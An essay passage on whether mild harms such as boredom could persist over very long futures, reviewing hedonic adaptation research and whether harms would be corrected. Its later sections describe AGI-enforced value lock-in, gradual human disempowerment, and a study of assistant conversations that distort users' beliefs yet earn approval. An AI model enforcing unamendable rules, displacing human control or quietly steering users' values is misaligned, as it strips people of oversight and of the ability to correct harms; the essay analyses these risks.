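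We can't settle these cases by asking the people concerned. Astral Codex Ten describes a story in *Deep Utopia* about a foundation that spends a fortune improving a space heater. The trustees connect the heater to an AI, and the heater eventually becomes superintelligent. At the end, a character asks what the trustees should have done if the heater had asked, early on, to remain a heater. A designed child who turned down the chance to have wider interests would pose the same problem. She would be glad of her choice if she refused, and probably also if she accepted.

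Pointing out that somebody shaped her preferences isn't enough either. Scripter mentions that the philosopher Michael Cholbi regards the desire for work as an adaptive preference, one that people have because they have adjusted to their circumstances. If such adjustment discredited a preference, it would count against the trucker's love of trucking as well as the child's love of her tune.

Designed contentment also makes it harder to tell whether people are content. A drab life differs from a mildly bad one mainly in whether the person minds, and at present we can learn something about this from what people say and do. Editing could make that evidence unreliable. A treatment that stopped people from complaining but left a faint unease might look the same from outside as one that removed the unease. People in such a future could live with persistent mild disvalue for millions of years without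 reporting it or trying to change it.

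## Hedonic adaptation: which good and bad changes wear off

People's feelings about a change in their circumstances often fade with time, even if no one edits their minds. This is called hedonic adaptation, and it could make a slightly bored future either better or worse. If people got used to boredom, a million years of it might be unpleasant only for the first few years. But they might also get used to comfort, safety and long life, which would leave less pleasure to offset any remaining boredom.

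### The treadmill and the set point

The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed the hedonic treadmill in 1971. In this theory, as Diener, Lucas and Scollon explain in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (2006), people react briefly to good and bad events and then return to neutral, much as they stop noticing a smell. They keep pursuing happiness because they wrongly expect the next achievement or relationship to make a lasting difference. In set-point theory, people also return to a baseline, but each person has their own, which depends largely on genes and temperament.

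According to the strict treadmill theory, constant conditions, good or bad, eventually stop affecting how people feel. After a few years, life in paradise and life in a dull waiting room would both feel neutral. Diener and colleagues accepted that people adapt but thought the evidence required five revisions to the theory.

The most important revision for comparing futures is that people usually return to a level above neutral. In one review, about three quarters of the samples reported more pleasant than unpleasant feelings, and later work found the same among most of the Amish, Maasai and Inughuit people surveyed. Diener and colleagues suggest that a mildly good mood is useful because it motivates people to explore and take on new goals.

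The other revisions complicate the theory. Set points differ between people, and identical twins raised apart are much more alike in wellbeing than fraternal twins raised apart. One person can have several set points, since pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction can move in different directions. Set points can also change: in a large German sample, 24% of people had a significantly different level of life satisfaction after 17 years. People also differ in how far they adapt to the same event.

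If their set point is positive, people with a chronic mild bad may drift back to a level well above zero. But the theory doesn't guarantee a positive set point. Someone whose set point was slightly below zero would return there after every piece of good fortune, so adaptation would keep that life mildly bad. Diener and colleagues also report that unpleasant feelings are more stable than pleasant ones. In an Australian panel, people's levels of unpleasant feeling measured eight years apart correlated at 0.48, compared with 0.23 for pleasant feelings.

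### Marriage, bereavement and job loss

The best evidence on adaptation comes from panel studies, which survey the same people every year. Researchers can then compare a widow's happiness before and after her husband's death, instead of comparing her with people who may always have been happier or unhappier than she was.

Lucas, Clark, Georgellis and Diener used this method in *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), which followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years. People's satisfaction fell sharply when they lost their jobs and then partly recovered. On average, it didn't return to its old level even after they found work again. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to a new spell of unemployment.

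The same four researchers compared six events in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008), using 20 annual waves of the German data. They estimated how much each event changed a person's satisfaction in the first year, the second year and so on, with a final category for five years or more. The table shows the first and last of these estimates, in points on a scale from 0 to 10, after allowing for income, health and other differences.

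| Event | Men, first year | Men, after five years or more | Women, first year | Women, after five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a spouse | −1.02 | +0.31 | −1.02 | +0.32 |
| Unemployment | −0.76 | −0.52 | −0.53 | −0.15 |
| Layoff | −0.25 | +0.06 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Divorce | −0.07 | +0.56 | −0.05 | +0.30 |
| Birth of a child | +0.06 | −0.06 | +0.18 | −0.05 |
| Marriage | +0.31 | −0.08 | +0.39 | −0.16 |

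Clark and colleagues concluded that people adapt fully to every event except unemployment. Losing a spouse had the largest immediate effect, but most of it was gone after two years. The boost from marriage took about as long to disappear. Unemployed men, though, were at least as dissatisfied in their fifth year without work as in their first. (For women, the long-run estimate rests on only 33 observations, so it is unreliable.)

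Adaptation to layoffs differs from adaptation to unemployment because the calculation separates losing a job from being without one. Someone who is laid off and soon finds work gets over it. The estimates for unemployment cover only people who are still unemployed, and so still in the condition that made them unhappy.

Other work using much of the same German data finds less complete adaptation to divorce and bereavement. In *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* (2007), Richard Lucas lists both, along with unemployment and disability, among the events associated with lasting changes in wellbeing. Diener and colleagues report that widows took about eight years to return to nearly their earlier level of wellbeing.

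The disagreement is partly about statistical method, and may also be partly about which years count as a person's baseline. Men's satisfaction was already about half a point down in the year before a divorce. If the unhappy years before a divorce are included in the baseline, almost any later level of satisfaction will look like a recovery. The choice of baseline also affects the results for marriage. *Adaptation and the Easterlin Paradox* (Clark, 2015) describes a study that compared married people with themselves several years before the wedding, when they may not yet have met their partners, and found only partial adaptation.

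The finding about unemployment has been replicated more consistently than the others. Clark reports the same result in Britain, Russia and Australia and among Korean men, but partial adaptation in Switzerland. The effect of marriage varies more between countries, and marriage seems to make Russians and Korean men lastingly happier.

The German estimates compare unemployment with being outside the labour force, which covers students, homemakers and early retirees. Men were only 0.23 points less satisfied outside the labour force than in a job, and for women the difference was close to zero. The lasting drop in satisfaction seems to come from wanting a job and not having one, rather than from not working, so these estimates don't show that people would never get used to a world in which AI does all the work. *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025) found no sign that unemployment hurts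 less in German regions where it is more common and might carry less stigma, but even the regions with the highest unemployment are a long way from a society without jobs.

### Disability, noise, poverty and money

The most famous study of adaptation, which Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman published in 1978, compared lottery winners and people paralysed in accidents with a comparison group. When Diener and colleagues recalculated the results, the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, which most psychologists would call a large difference. The 22 lottery winners were slightly more satisfied than other people, but the sample was too small to show whether this was chance, and nobody had measured their happiness before they won. The study therefore doesn't show that either group ends up about as happy as other people, although people often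 cite it as showing this for both.

Later studies measured people's satisfaction before and after they became disabled. Lucas followed people for an average of seven years on each side of the onset and found very little adaptation. Those officially classed as completely disabled were 1.2 standard deviations below their earlier satisfaction. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, used British data, one of Lucas's two sources, and found much more adaptation. They tested whether disability lowers people's satisfaction less the longer they have been disabled. By their estimate, about half of the initial loss wears off for people with moderate disabilities, and about 30% for people who can't manage at least one everyday activity, such as climbing stairs.

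Oswald and Powdthavee aren't certain what causes the gap, but they think it arises mainly because they compared each person only with that same person at other times, while Lucas's method also uses differences between people. They call their own figures illustrative, but both sides agree that a large part of the loss remains.

People also seem not to adapt to some much milder conditions. In *Community Noise Problems* (1982), Neil Weinstein interviewed people who lived beside a new highway and found them no less irritated 16 months after it opened than they had been after four. Traffic noise is closer to slight boredom than bereavement is, because it is a small annoyance that comes back every day.

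Poverty also seems hard to get used to. In a German study that Clark reviews, satisfaction dropped sharply when people fell below 60% of the median income, and the drop didn't shrink the longer they stayed there. By contrast, the effect of a rise in income fades. In a study that followed about 8,000 West Germans, it was only 42% as large after four years as after one. In a randomized trial in Uganda, disabled people received orthotics (supports such as braces) that helped them move about. A year later they could still move better, but the improvement in their wellbeing was gone.

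Clark concludes that people adapt to bad changes more slowly than to good ones, and sometimes not at all. If this held generally, it would count against comfortable futures. The life described earlier has 6 units of goods and half a unit of boredom. If boredom kept 70% of its force, as severe disability does in Oswald and Powdthavee's estimate, it would still subtract 0.35 units. The life would then become mildly bad if its goods lost more than about 94% of their force. Complete adaptation to goods would have this effect, but the evidence that most people return to a positive level suggests that it doesn't happen.

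There are also exceptions on both sides. People get over most of the grief of losing a spouse, though that is a far greater loss than falling into poverty, and some gains seem to last. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives, with no sign of the effect wearing off, though the effect on day-to-day happiness was smaller.

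Uncertainty may partly explain why people adapt to some bad conditions better than others. Clark cites a suggestion that people adapt better to a single shock, such as losing mobility, than to conditions that involve ongoing uncertainty, such as anxiety and pain. Clark also cites a finding that British workers hardly adapt to job insecurity. Permanent boredom in a safe world would involve very little uncertainty, which is a reason to expect it to fade.

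The closest evidence on boredom in Clark's review comes from a study of young Flemish workers who had more education than their jobs required. They were clearly less satisfied with their jobs than they would have been in jobs that matched their education, but the difference shrank as they gained experience. They may have got used to undemanding work, or their work may have become more demanding.

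### Satisfied with life, or in a good mood?

Most of this research measures life satisfaction, which is a judgment, but hedonists care about feelings. The two can adapt at different speeds. *Subjective Well-Being and Adaptation to Life Events* (Luhmann et al., 2012) combined longitudinal results from 188 publications and found that the same event often affects feelings and judgments differently. For most events, the effects on judgments were stronger and more consistent.

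Unemployment, for example, made people more anxious and less happy for only about a year in a German study that Clark describes. Sadness and dissatisfaction with life didn't fade, and anger didn't rise at first but then grew. So a hedonist could say that about half the harm wears off, while someone who trusts people's overall judgments of their lives would say that almost none does. This disagreement is visible only when a study measures both emotions and life satisfaction.

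Adaptation to boredom could also affect feelings and judgments separately. People might stop finding their days unpleasant but still think their lives are dull, or they might accept dull lives but still feel restless every afternoon. A hedonist would count only the second case as a chronic mild bad, and life-satisfaction surveys would probably miss it.

### Getting used to it, or using the scale differently

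A person whose score returns to its old level may not feel as she used to. She may have changed what she means by a 7. Economists call this rescaling, and Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, show how it differs from the treadmill. Let c be a person's circumstances and a her aspirations. The function h gives how satisfied she really is, and f turns this into a score:

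- Treadmill: score = f(h(c, a))
- Rescaling: score = f(h(c), a)

If the treadmill explanation is right, higher aspirations make a person harder to satisfy. If she is rescaling, she is as satisfied as her circumstances warrant but gives the same level of satisfaction a lower score. Both explanations predict the same scores, and Prati and Senik say that no study has definitively separated them. Both could be true at once.

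Prati and Senik's way round the problem is to ask people how satisfied they were in the past. For example, suppose a woman rated her life at 7 before AI took over her work, and rates it at 7 again a year later. She appears to have adapted completely. But when someone asks about her old life, she now gives it 7.5. If her whole scale has simply shifted, we can convert her present score to the old scale by adding the difference between her original rating and her memory of it:

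7 + (7 − 7.5) = 6.5

She has lost half a point, and the loss hasn't worn off. She has only become a more lenient marker.

Prati and Senik found something like this on a national scale in Ukraine, where average life satisfaction scores were the same in 2023 as in 2018. After correcting for rescaling, they found that the Russian invasion had made Ukrainians significantly less satisfied. In the United States, average scores hardly changed from the 1950s to the early 2000s, but the corrected series rises roughly in line with income, health and education.

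These corrections depend on memory. Prati and Senik allow for errors in recall but assume that the average error is the same however long ago the period was. A defender of the treadmill will say that people recall how they used to live, not how they felt, and work out how satisfied they would be with that life now. On that view, the woman rates her old job at 7.5 because it looks better to her now than it did then, and her present 7 means the same as a 7 did before.

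Harrison's method doesn't rely on people's memories. If the scale has stretched, so that the same change in real satisfaction covers fewer points, events such as losing a job should move people's scores less than they used to. He analysed about 650,000 German observations from 1991 to 2022 and found that the average effect of five major events had fallen by about 35%. If the events still hurt or please people as much as they did in the early 1990s, each point on the scale now stands for about 1.5 times as much satisfaction as it did then. A recent average of 7.4 would therefore be about 11 on the old scale, above its maximum of 10.

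An average of 11 out of 10 means only that an ordinary life today would be better than the best life people had in mind in 1991, so it isn't a refutation. A more serious weakness is that the effects of only three of the five events declined. Separation and the death of a partner mattered as much at the end as at the beginning, but a stretched scale should have shrunk every effect. Harrison replies that these two estimates are the least precise. He also acknowledges that some events may really hurt less than they used to.

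He tried another test in *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If people are happier than their scores suggest, the scores should have become worse at predicting who leaves a job or a relationship, but they haven't. In the comments, Harrison described this as weak evidence that the scale hasn't shifted, and said that it doesn't rule out stretching. Older evidence against rescaling comes from Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger, who found that people's circumstances have similar effects on their moods and on their satisfaction scores, whereas rescaling should distort only the scores.

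Rescaling may matter most for the events that studies of adaptation rely on. Kaiser (2021), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, found in British data that unemployment and widowhood have particularly strong effects on how people use the scale. If so, some of the apparent recovery of widows may come from using the scale differently, and the true effect of unemployment may also differ from the estimates.

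Satisfaction scores also measure mild changes poorly. Kaiser and Prati (2025), in *Why you should measure subjective changes*, point out that a person's income must typically grow more than tenfold to raise their score by one point. Among British people whose score was the same two years running, 37% still said they felt better or worse than the year before. Major life events explained 4 to 12 times as much of the variation in the changes in satisfaction that people reported directly as in the differences between their annual scores. A study that relied on annual scores could easily miss a lasting loss as small as slight boredom.

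If rescaling accounts for much of what looks like adaptation, the effects of good and bad changes last longer than the scores suggest. These would include the benefits of a comfortable future and the boredom of a dull one.

### Why minds adapt

If we knew why people adapt at all, we might be able to tell whether they would adapt to boredom. Luis Rayo and Gary Becker proposed an evolutionary explanation in 2007. As Oswald and Powdthavee summarize it, feelings adjust to circumstances much as the eye adjusts to the amount of light. The model assumes that happiness guides action but has two limits. It can't rise or fall without end, and people can't detect very small differences in it.

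Suppose a forager can distinguish eleven levels of happiness, from 0 to 10, and can gather up to 1,000 grams of berries a day. If the levels are spread evenly over the whole range, each step covers 100 grams, and a place that yields 510 grams feels the same as one that yields 540. If they are spread only from 450 to 550 grams, around what she expects, each step covers 10 grams and she can easily tell which place is better. When she moves to a valley where 800 grams is normal, the range has to move too for her to keep making good choices, and 800 grams then feels no better than 500 did before.

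On this account, people should get used to anything steady and predictable, including a constant lack of stimulation. But the model explains how feelings help people choose between options, and boredom may serve a different purpose. Trudel and colleagues suggest that it works like thirst, which people don't get used to because doing so would be fatal. If that's right, we shouldn't expect boredom to fade while the need remains.

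Two explanations of why some changes wear off involve attention. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert argue that people attend to an event, react to it, explain it and then adapt, so an event they can't make sense of keeps affecting them. Kahneman and Richard Thaler predicted that people adapt to conditions they stop noticing and fail to adapt to those that keep drawing their attention. When Diener and colleagues reviewed these ideas, nobody had yet tested them rigorously. Wilson and Gilbert's theory implies that boredom should fade, because it is easy to explain. On Kahneman and Thaler's theory it may not, because a bored person has little else to attend to.

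In *The Pursuit of Happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) used computer simulations to study the benefits of dissatisfaction. Their simulated agents used reinforcement learning, which means they learned by trial and error which actions bring reward. Ordinary agents counted only the reward from the task. Others also counted how that reward compared with what they expected and with a level they aspired to. When one of these other agents finds a decent source of food, it soon comes to expect it. Its reward then falls below its aspiration, which counts as a loss, so it looks for something better.

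In a wide range of simulated environments, agents that made comparisons learned faster and collected more of the task's reward than ordinary agents. They were also less happy, in the sense that they registered a lower total. But agents that compared too much did worse, as did agents with many similar options to choose from.

The simulations show how evolution, or an engineer who wanted capable agents, might produce a mild, lasting dissatisfaction as a by-product of making agents that learn well. But the programs are simple, and a low reward total isn't evidence that anything feels bad. The benefit comes from exploring places that might be better, so the dissatisfaction would no longer be useful in a civilization that had already found the best way to do most things, though it could persist.

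### What is left after a thousand years

For long-run comparisons, it matters surprisingly little how fast a feeling fades. Suppose a change lowers someone's wellbeing by 1 point at first, and that the loss then shrinks towards a residual, r, which never goes away. After t years the loss is

r + (1 − r) × e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is the time constant, the number of years it takes the temporary part of the loss to shrink to about 37% of its original size. Over a long period of T years, the total loss is approximately

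r × T + (1 − r) × τ

The residual's contribution grows in proportion to the length of the life, while the temporary part adds the same amount however long the life is. A one-point loss that fades with a time constant of 2 years and leaves no residual totals 2 point-years over 1,000 years. If a fifth of the loss remains, the residual adds 200 point-years and the temporary part adds 1.6, for a total of about 202.

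| Residual | Total over 10 years, τ = 2 | Total over 1,000 years, τ = 2 | Total over 1,000 years, τ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 52 | 69 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 202 | 216 |

A residual of 0.05 is hardly noticeable over ten years but accounts for nearly all of the loss over a thousand. When the residual is 0.2, slowing adaptation tenfold raises the total loss by only 7%.

Panel studies measure the residual least well. Clark and colleagues report full adaptation when the long-run effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Even their most precise long-run estimate, for mothers, could be off by about 0.07 points in either direction. A permanent loss of 0.05 points would fall within that margin. Over a thousand years it would add up to 50 point-years, 25 times the total from a one-point loss that decays with a time constant of two years.

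Short follow-up is a further problem. Clark and colleagues could in principle follow someone for 19 years after an event, but most people were in the survey for far less time. In the German result on income, the effect after four years is 42% as large as after one. It could be fading to nothing with a time constant of about 3.5 years, or fading with a time constant of 2 years towards 17% of its initial size. Both curves fit the two figures, but for each point of initial gain, the first gives a total of 3.5 point-years over a millennium and the second gives about 172.

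A residual that lasts twenty years might disappear after two hundred, or a person who had coped for a century might stop coping. Nobody has data on how people adapt over centuries, and the formula keeps the residual constant for a thousand years only because that is the simplest assumption.

Panel studies also follow people through a change, whereas most people in a long dull future would never have known anything else. Oswald and Powdthavee's data included 129 people who were disabled in every year of the survey. Their average satisfaction was about 4.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.3 for people who were never disabled. This suggests that a lasting condition can keep affecting satisfaction, but it doesn't show how much of the gap the disability caused, because the data include no period before these people were disabled.

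Differences between countries are probably the best available guide to conditions that affect everyone from birth. Diener and colleagues report survey scores from the early 1980s, calculated by subtracting unpleasant feelings from pleasant ones, on a scale from −5 to 5. The average was 2.33 in Canada and 0.33 in Russia. A country's wealth and respect for human rights predict such differences well, which would be surprising if people adapted fully to the conditions they grew up in. Culture and differences in how people answer surveys may account for some of the gap. Still, in all eight countries that Diener and colleagues list, including poor or repressive ones, people reported more pleasant feelings than unpleasant ones on average.

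None of this may apply to minds that differ from ours. People who could alter their brains might choose a higher set point, or adapt to bad things but not to good ones. A digital mind might have no set point, or only the one its designers gave it, and it might not exist long enough to adapt. Suppose a dull task causes a loss of 1 point at first, with no residual. If a single mind does the task for a thousand years, the total loss is 2 point-years with the time constant used above. If its operators instead run a fresh copy every morning and delete it at night, each copy is on its first day, and the total loss over the thousand years is about 1,000 point-years.

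## Whether a mild harm would last or be corrected

Even if people never got used to being slightly bored, they could still do something about it. Boredom prompts people to look for something better to do, and a technologically mature society would be very good at finding it. If boredom became widespread in such a society, it might last a few centuries, a tiny part of a million-year future. This is probably the most serious objection to worrying about persistent mild disvalue, because people can accept it whatever they think about wellbeing or about adding up harms.

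The objection has three premises:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. The people affected, or others, care enough to act.
3. Those who care have the power to correct it.

A long future strengthens the objection because it gives people many chances to correct a harm. If they had only a 1% chance of doing so each century, the harm would last 10,000 years on average, or 1% of a million years. For it to have a reasonable chance of lasting the full million, at least one of the objection's premises would have to fail almost completely, so that the chance of correction was about one in 10,000 per century or less.

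### Would anyone notice?

When people look back on something unpleasant, they often ignore how long it lasted. Psychologists call this duration neglect. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 people put one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the same people did this with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which still hurt, but less. When given a choice of which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

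The usual explanation is that people judge a past experience mainly by its worst moment and its end. In this invented example, the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first minute and then falls steadily to 6.

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total (pain × seconds) | 480 | 690 |
| Average of worst moment and end | 8 | 7 |

The long trial contains 44% more pain, but people who judge by the second row will remember it as the better one.

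Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in hospitals. They recorded the pain of 154 patients during a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel) and of 133 during lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones. The patients' later judgments of the total pain closely followed how much it hurt at the worst moment and in the last three minutes. The colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but their length didn't predict how patients felt about them afterwards, according to Mind Hacks' *Why you might prefer more pain* (2013).

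Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman then ran a randomized trial with 682 patients, reported in *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003). For half the patients, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which prolonged the procedure but made its last moments less painful (1.7 out of 10 instead of 2.5). These patients rated the whole experience as slightly less unpleasant (4.4 instead of 4.9) and were slightly more likely to return for another colonoscopy.

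People seem to remember milder experiences differently. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in three countries in which people's judgments of a whole day depended mostly on their average feeling, weighted by how long each part of the day lasted, and hardly at all on how the day ended. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports an experiment with a demanding mental task in which the average, peak and final discomfort all affected how much discomfort people remembered, but the total did not.

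An average reflects how a day was divided up, but not how many such days there were. If boredom is constant at 1, then its peak, end and average are all 1, whether it lasts an afternoon or a million years. Someone who judged futures the way people judge remembered episodes would rate both the same. This is a weak reason to distrust our first reaction to a dull future, because the experiments tested memories of things that had just happened, whereas someone comparing futures can read how long each one lasts. The experiments also don't show that adding up value over time is the right way to value a future.

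Duration neglect doesn't undermine the first premise. People in a dull future can notice that they are bored today without adding up their boredom over time, just as the participants with a hand in cold water knew that it hurt.

Harms that don't feel bad are easier to miss. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who had sent personal messages written by the AI later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

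Developers who train AI on such ratings could therefore reinforce a harm that users would object to on reflection. But Sharma and colleagues also allow that people may simply like to defer. Boredom is unpleasant by definition, so bored people are unlikely to rate it highly. The first premise is fairly safe for boredom, unless someone has engineered people to be content or to stop complaining.

### Would anyone care enough?

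Anything that makes a mild harm large in total also makes a remedy more valuable. A bored person with a very long life, for example, has more reason to get rid of her boredom than a bored person today. If boredom takes away 0.1 units of welfare a year, she will lose 100 units over a thousand years, so a remedy is worth a lot of effort.

She may still put off finding a new pursuit. Suppose the search would take one tiresome afternoon, worth −1, and would end boredom worth −0.001 a day. The benefit would outweigh the effort in under three years. But if a tiresome afternoon tomorrow always seems even 1% less bad than one today, she will wait, because waiting seems to spare her 0.01 and adds only 0.001 of boredom. If she does this every day for a thousand years, the boredom will total about −365, far worse than the single afternoon she avoided.

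People may also fail to correct a mild harm because the remedy requires them to cooperate. An amateur orchestra might relieve the boredom of a thousand people by 1 unit each but leave its founder 50 units worse off. It would be well worth founding, but nobody would gain by being the founder. Problems like this are common now, but an AI assistant that could organize the orchestra would solve most of them with almost no burden on anyone, so it is hard to see how they could keep people bored for a million years.

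The second premise is much weaker when the harm falls on beings who can't speak for themselves. Dickens argues in *“Disappointing Futures” Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* that civilization has improved people's lives mainly by letting them trade with one another, and has done little for those with nothing to trade, such as animals. Sympathy often isn't enough to make up for this. He cites a 2015 poll in which 32% of respondents said animals should have the same rights as people, although only about 5% were vegetarian.

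Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes a similar point about moral progress. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might not do it either, because people could design them never to complain.

If a trillion digital workers were slightly bored by their work but would do it equally well if contented, their owners could fix the problem at little cost, and a little sympathy would be enough to prompt them. Dickens thinks it highly likely that society will eventually replace factory farming with something more humane. But if boredom made the workers slightly more productive, competing firms would have a reason to keep them bored. This is plausible, because in the simulations described earlier, dissatisfied agents learned faster than satisfied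 ones. The workers wouldn't complain, and customers would have no obvious reason to investigate. Of the mild harms considered so far, this one seems the most likely to last, if digital workers can be bored at all.

### Would they have the power?

People who notice a harm and want to end it may be unable to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* that an institution could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to preserve almost any set of values and pursue them for millions or even trillions of years. AGI here means AI that could do all the work the institution needs to survive.

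Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) summarizes how this could work. A dominant power writes a constitution, builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and puts the AGI in charge of the police and the army. The power stores copies of the AGI in many places and occasionally reloads the original to check that later versions still have the same goals, as if the United States could bring back Madison and Hamilton to ask what they had meant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest further safeguards, such as a majority vote among many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds. In an extreme case, the institution could forbid any philosophy that might change its values.

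Forethought adds that many of the things that upset past regimes could disappear. Rulers might not die, parents and governments could design the next generation to share their views, and at technological maturity there would be no new inventions to disturb the balance of power. A regime also needn't be able to last forever at the start. If it can secure itself for 10 years, it can use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Seventeen such periods add up to more than a million years. With a 99% chance of surviving each period, the regime would have an 84% chance of lasting that long. With a 95% chance, it would have a 42% chance.

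These arguments show that lock-in may be possible, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim no more than that for their own. They allow that perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution with a goal its builders couldn't change later. They also think values might stabilize without much deliberate effort.

Lock-in does not by itself imply lasting boredom. A cruel dictator might want his enemies to suffer terribly, but hardly anyone wants other people to be slightly bored, so the boredom would have to be a side effect of a rule that exists for another reason. For example, a government might respond to a crisis by permanently banning all changes to human emotions and leaving all important decisions to machines. Ten thousand years later, the crisis is long over and people are bored, but the AGI still enforces the ban. This could happen only if the rule included no way to amend it.

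People could also lose control gradually, without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms and governments that keep humans in charge may also lose out to those that don't. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise describes loss of control as a build-up of many small decisions to hand something over to AI, each of which may be sensible by itself.

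In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy does, and growth could hide the change. A bored population with no influence would fit this description well, but whether its members could escape their boredom would depend on the remedy. They could presumably buy a treatment for boredom or better violin lessons, but their money couldn't make society need their work again.

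*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence now from having no realistic way of ever regaining it, and counts only permanent loss as an existential concern. The same distinction applies to mild harms. A population that has handed nearly everything over to AI but could take it back can still correct its mistakes.

The economist Tyler Cowen is unconvinced by the argument that humans could gradually lose control, and asks in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) when they ever had it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks humanity now controls its own course. But people have corrected many harms without overall control, and they could lose that ability.

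Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but omit the resistance that would slow the decline. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. He expects larger conflicts as AI spreads, and doubts that people would gradually lose power without resisting.

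That seems right about severe losses, but all of these people were defending their livelihoods, and people rarely riot over slight boredom. Jedlička also describes how a choice can last without anyone defending it. The Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of British railway tracks, and such standards are hard to change once everyone has built around them. A mildly dull way of organizing society could survive for the same reason, although the inconvenience of changing it may not be enough to preserve it for a million years.

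### Do most influences wash out?

Some people think that, apart from preventing extinction, nothing we do now will predictably change the distant future. Empires, religions and moral codes have come and gone, so the effects of today's decisions should eventually fade too. If so, any mild harm we could prevent today would have disappeared before long anyway.

Forethought replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. In the essay, MacAskill roughly estimates that our uncertainty about the value of the future, measured by its variance, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

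According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, sceptics who believe that only extinction has lasting effects should care about the survival of civilization, whoever runs it. That would remove the usual reason for working on AI alignment, since AIs that killed everyone would probably carry on a civilization of their own. Even human extinction may not end civilization permanently. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild it if humans died out and most other mammals survived.

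Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias) that any power that dominated Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilizations in about a billion years, so its dominance would not last forever. This is a good reply to claims about eternity, but a billion years of mild boredom would still be a thousand times as long as the futures discussed here.

The disagreement matters because a few very long-lasting harms can outweigh many temporary ones. The table is based on the assumption that a mild harm usually lasts 1,000 years but has a small chance of lasting a million.

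| Chance of lasting a million years | Expected duration | Share due to the long-lasting case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 11,000 years | 91% |
| 0.1% | about 2,000 years | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 1,100 years | 9% |

Even if 99 out of 100 mild harms were corrected, the one that lasted could account for most of the expected damage. The objection that mild harms would be corrected therefore succeeds only if lock-in is very unlikely to preserve one, and nobody can estimate that chance to within a factor of ten.

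### Should anyone work on it now?

People who want to do as much good as possible often compare problems by scale, neglectedness, and tractability, which means how much a given effort would achieve.

If lives are otherwise good, mild boredom is a small loss compared with extinction. In the earlier table of four futures, a good life was worth 6 and boredom took away half a unit. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would therefore do 12 times as much good as reducing the chance of permanent boredom by the same amount. If widespread boredom has only a one in ten chance of becoming permanent, preventing it is worth about a tenth as much, and the ratio rises to about 120. Replacing a mildly bad life worth −0.5 with one worth 6, however, gains slightly more than preventing extinction would. The same discount applies if such lives would probably improve without intervention.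 On a lexical view, preventing extreme suffering takes priority over preventing any of these outcomes.

Mild harms are neglected. Dickens wrote in 2020 that even disappointing futures, a much broader category, had received almost no discussion. Neglect makes the first research on a problem more valuable only if that research can find something useful.

Tractability is the weakest part of the case. Dickens asks why we should expect to succeed if future people who want a better world can't bring one about. He gives three possible answers: civilization may become harder to steer as it grows, we may live at an unusually influential time, and efforts to reduce extinction risk may not have lasting effects either. The first two make sense if lock-in is coming. But future people will know far more than we do about what bores them, so for boredom it seems better to leave them the means to fix it than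 to guess at a solution now.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* accepts that the case for improving the long-run future, beyond making sure we survive, depends on what concrete actions are available, but it describes these only briefly. Dickens thought there was a one in three chance that additional work on disappointing futures would do more good than additional work on existential risk. The chance must be lower for mild harms alone, which are a small part of what could make a future disappointing.

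### Keeping the ability to change course

MacAskill separates actions that keep humanity's options open from actions that steer it in a particular direction. If people can still change their laws and institutions, they can correct mild harms that nobody has thought of yet, so mild harms may not need a programme of their own.

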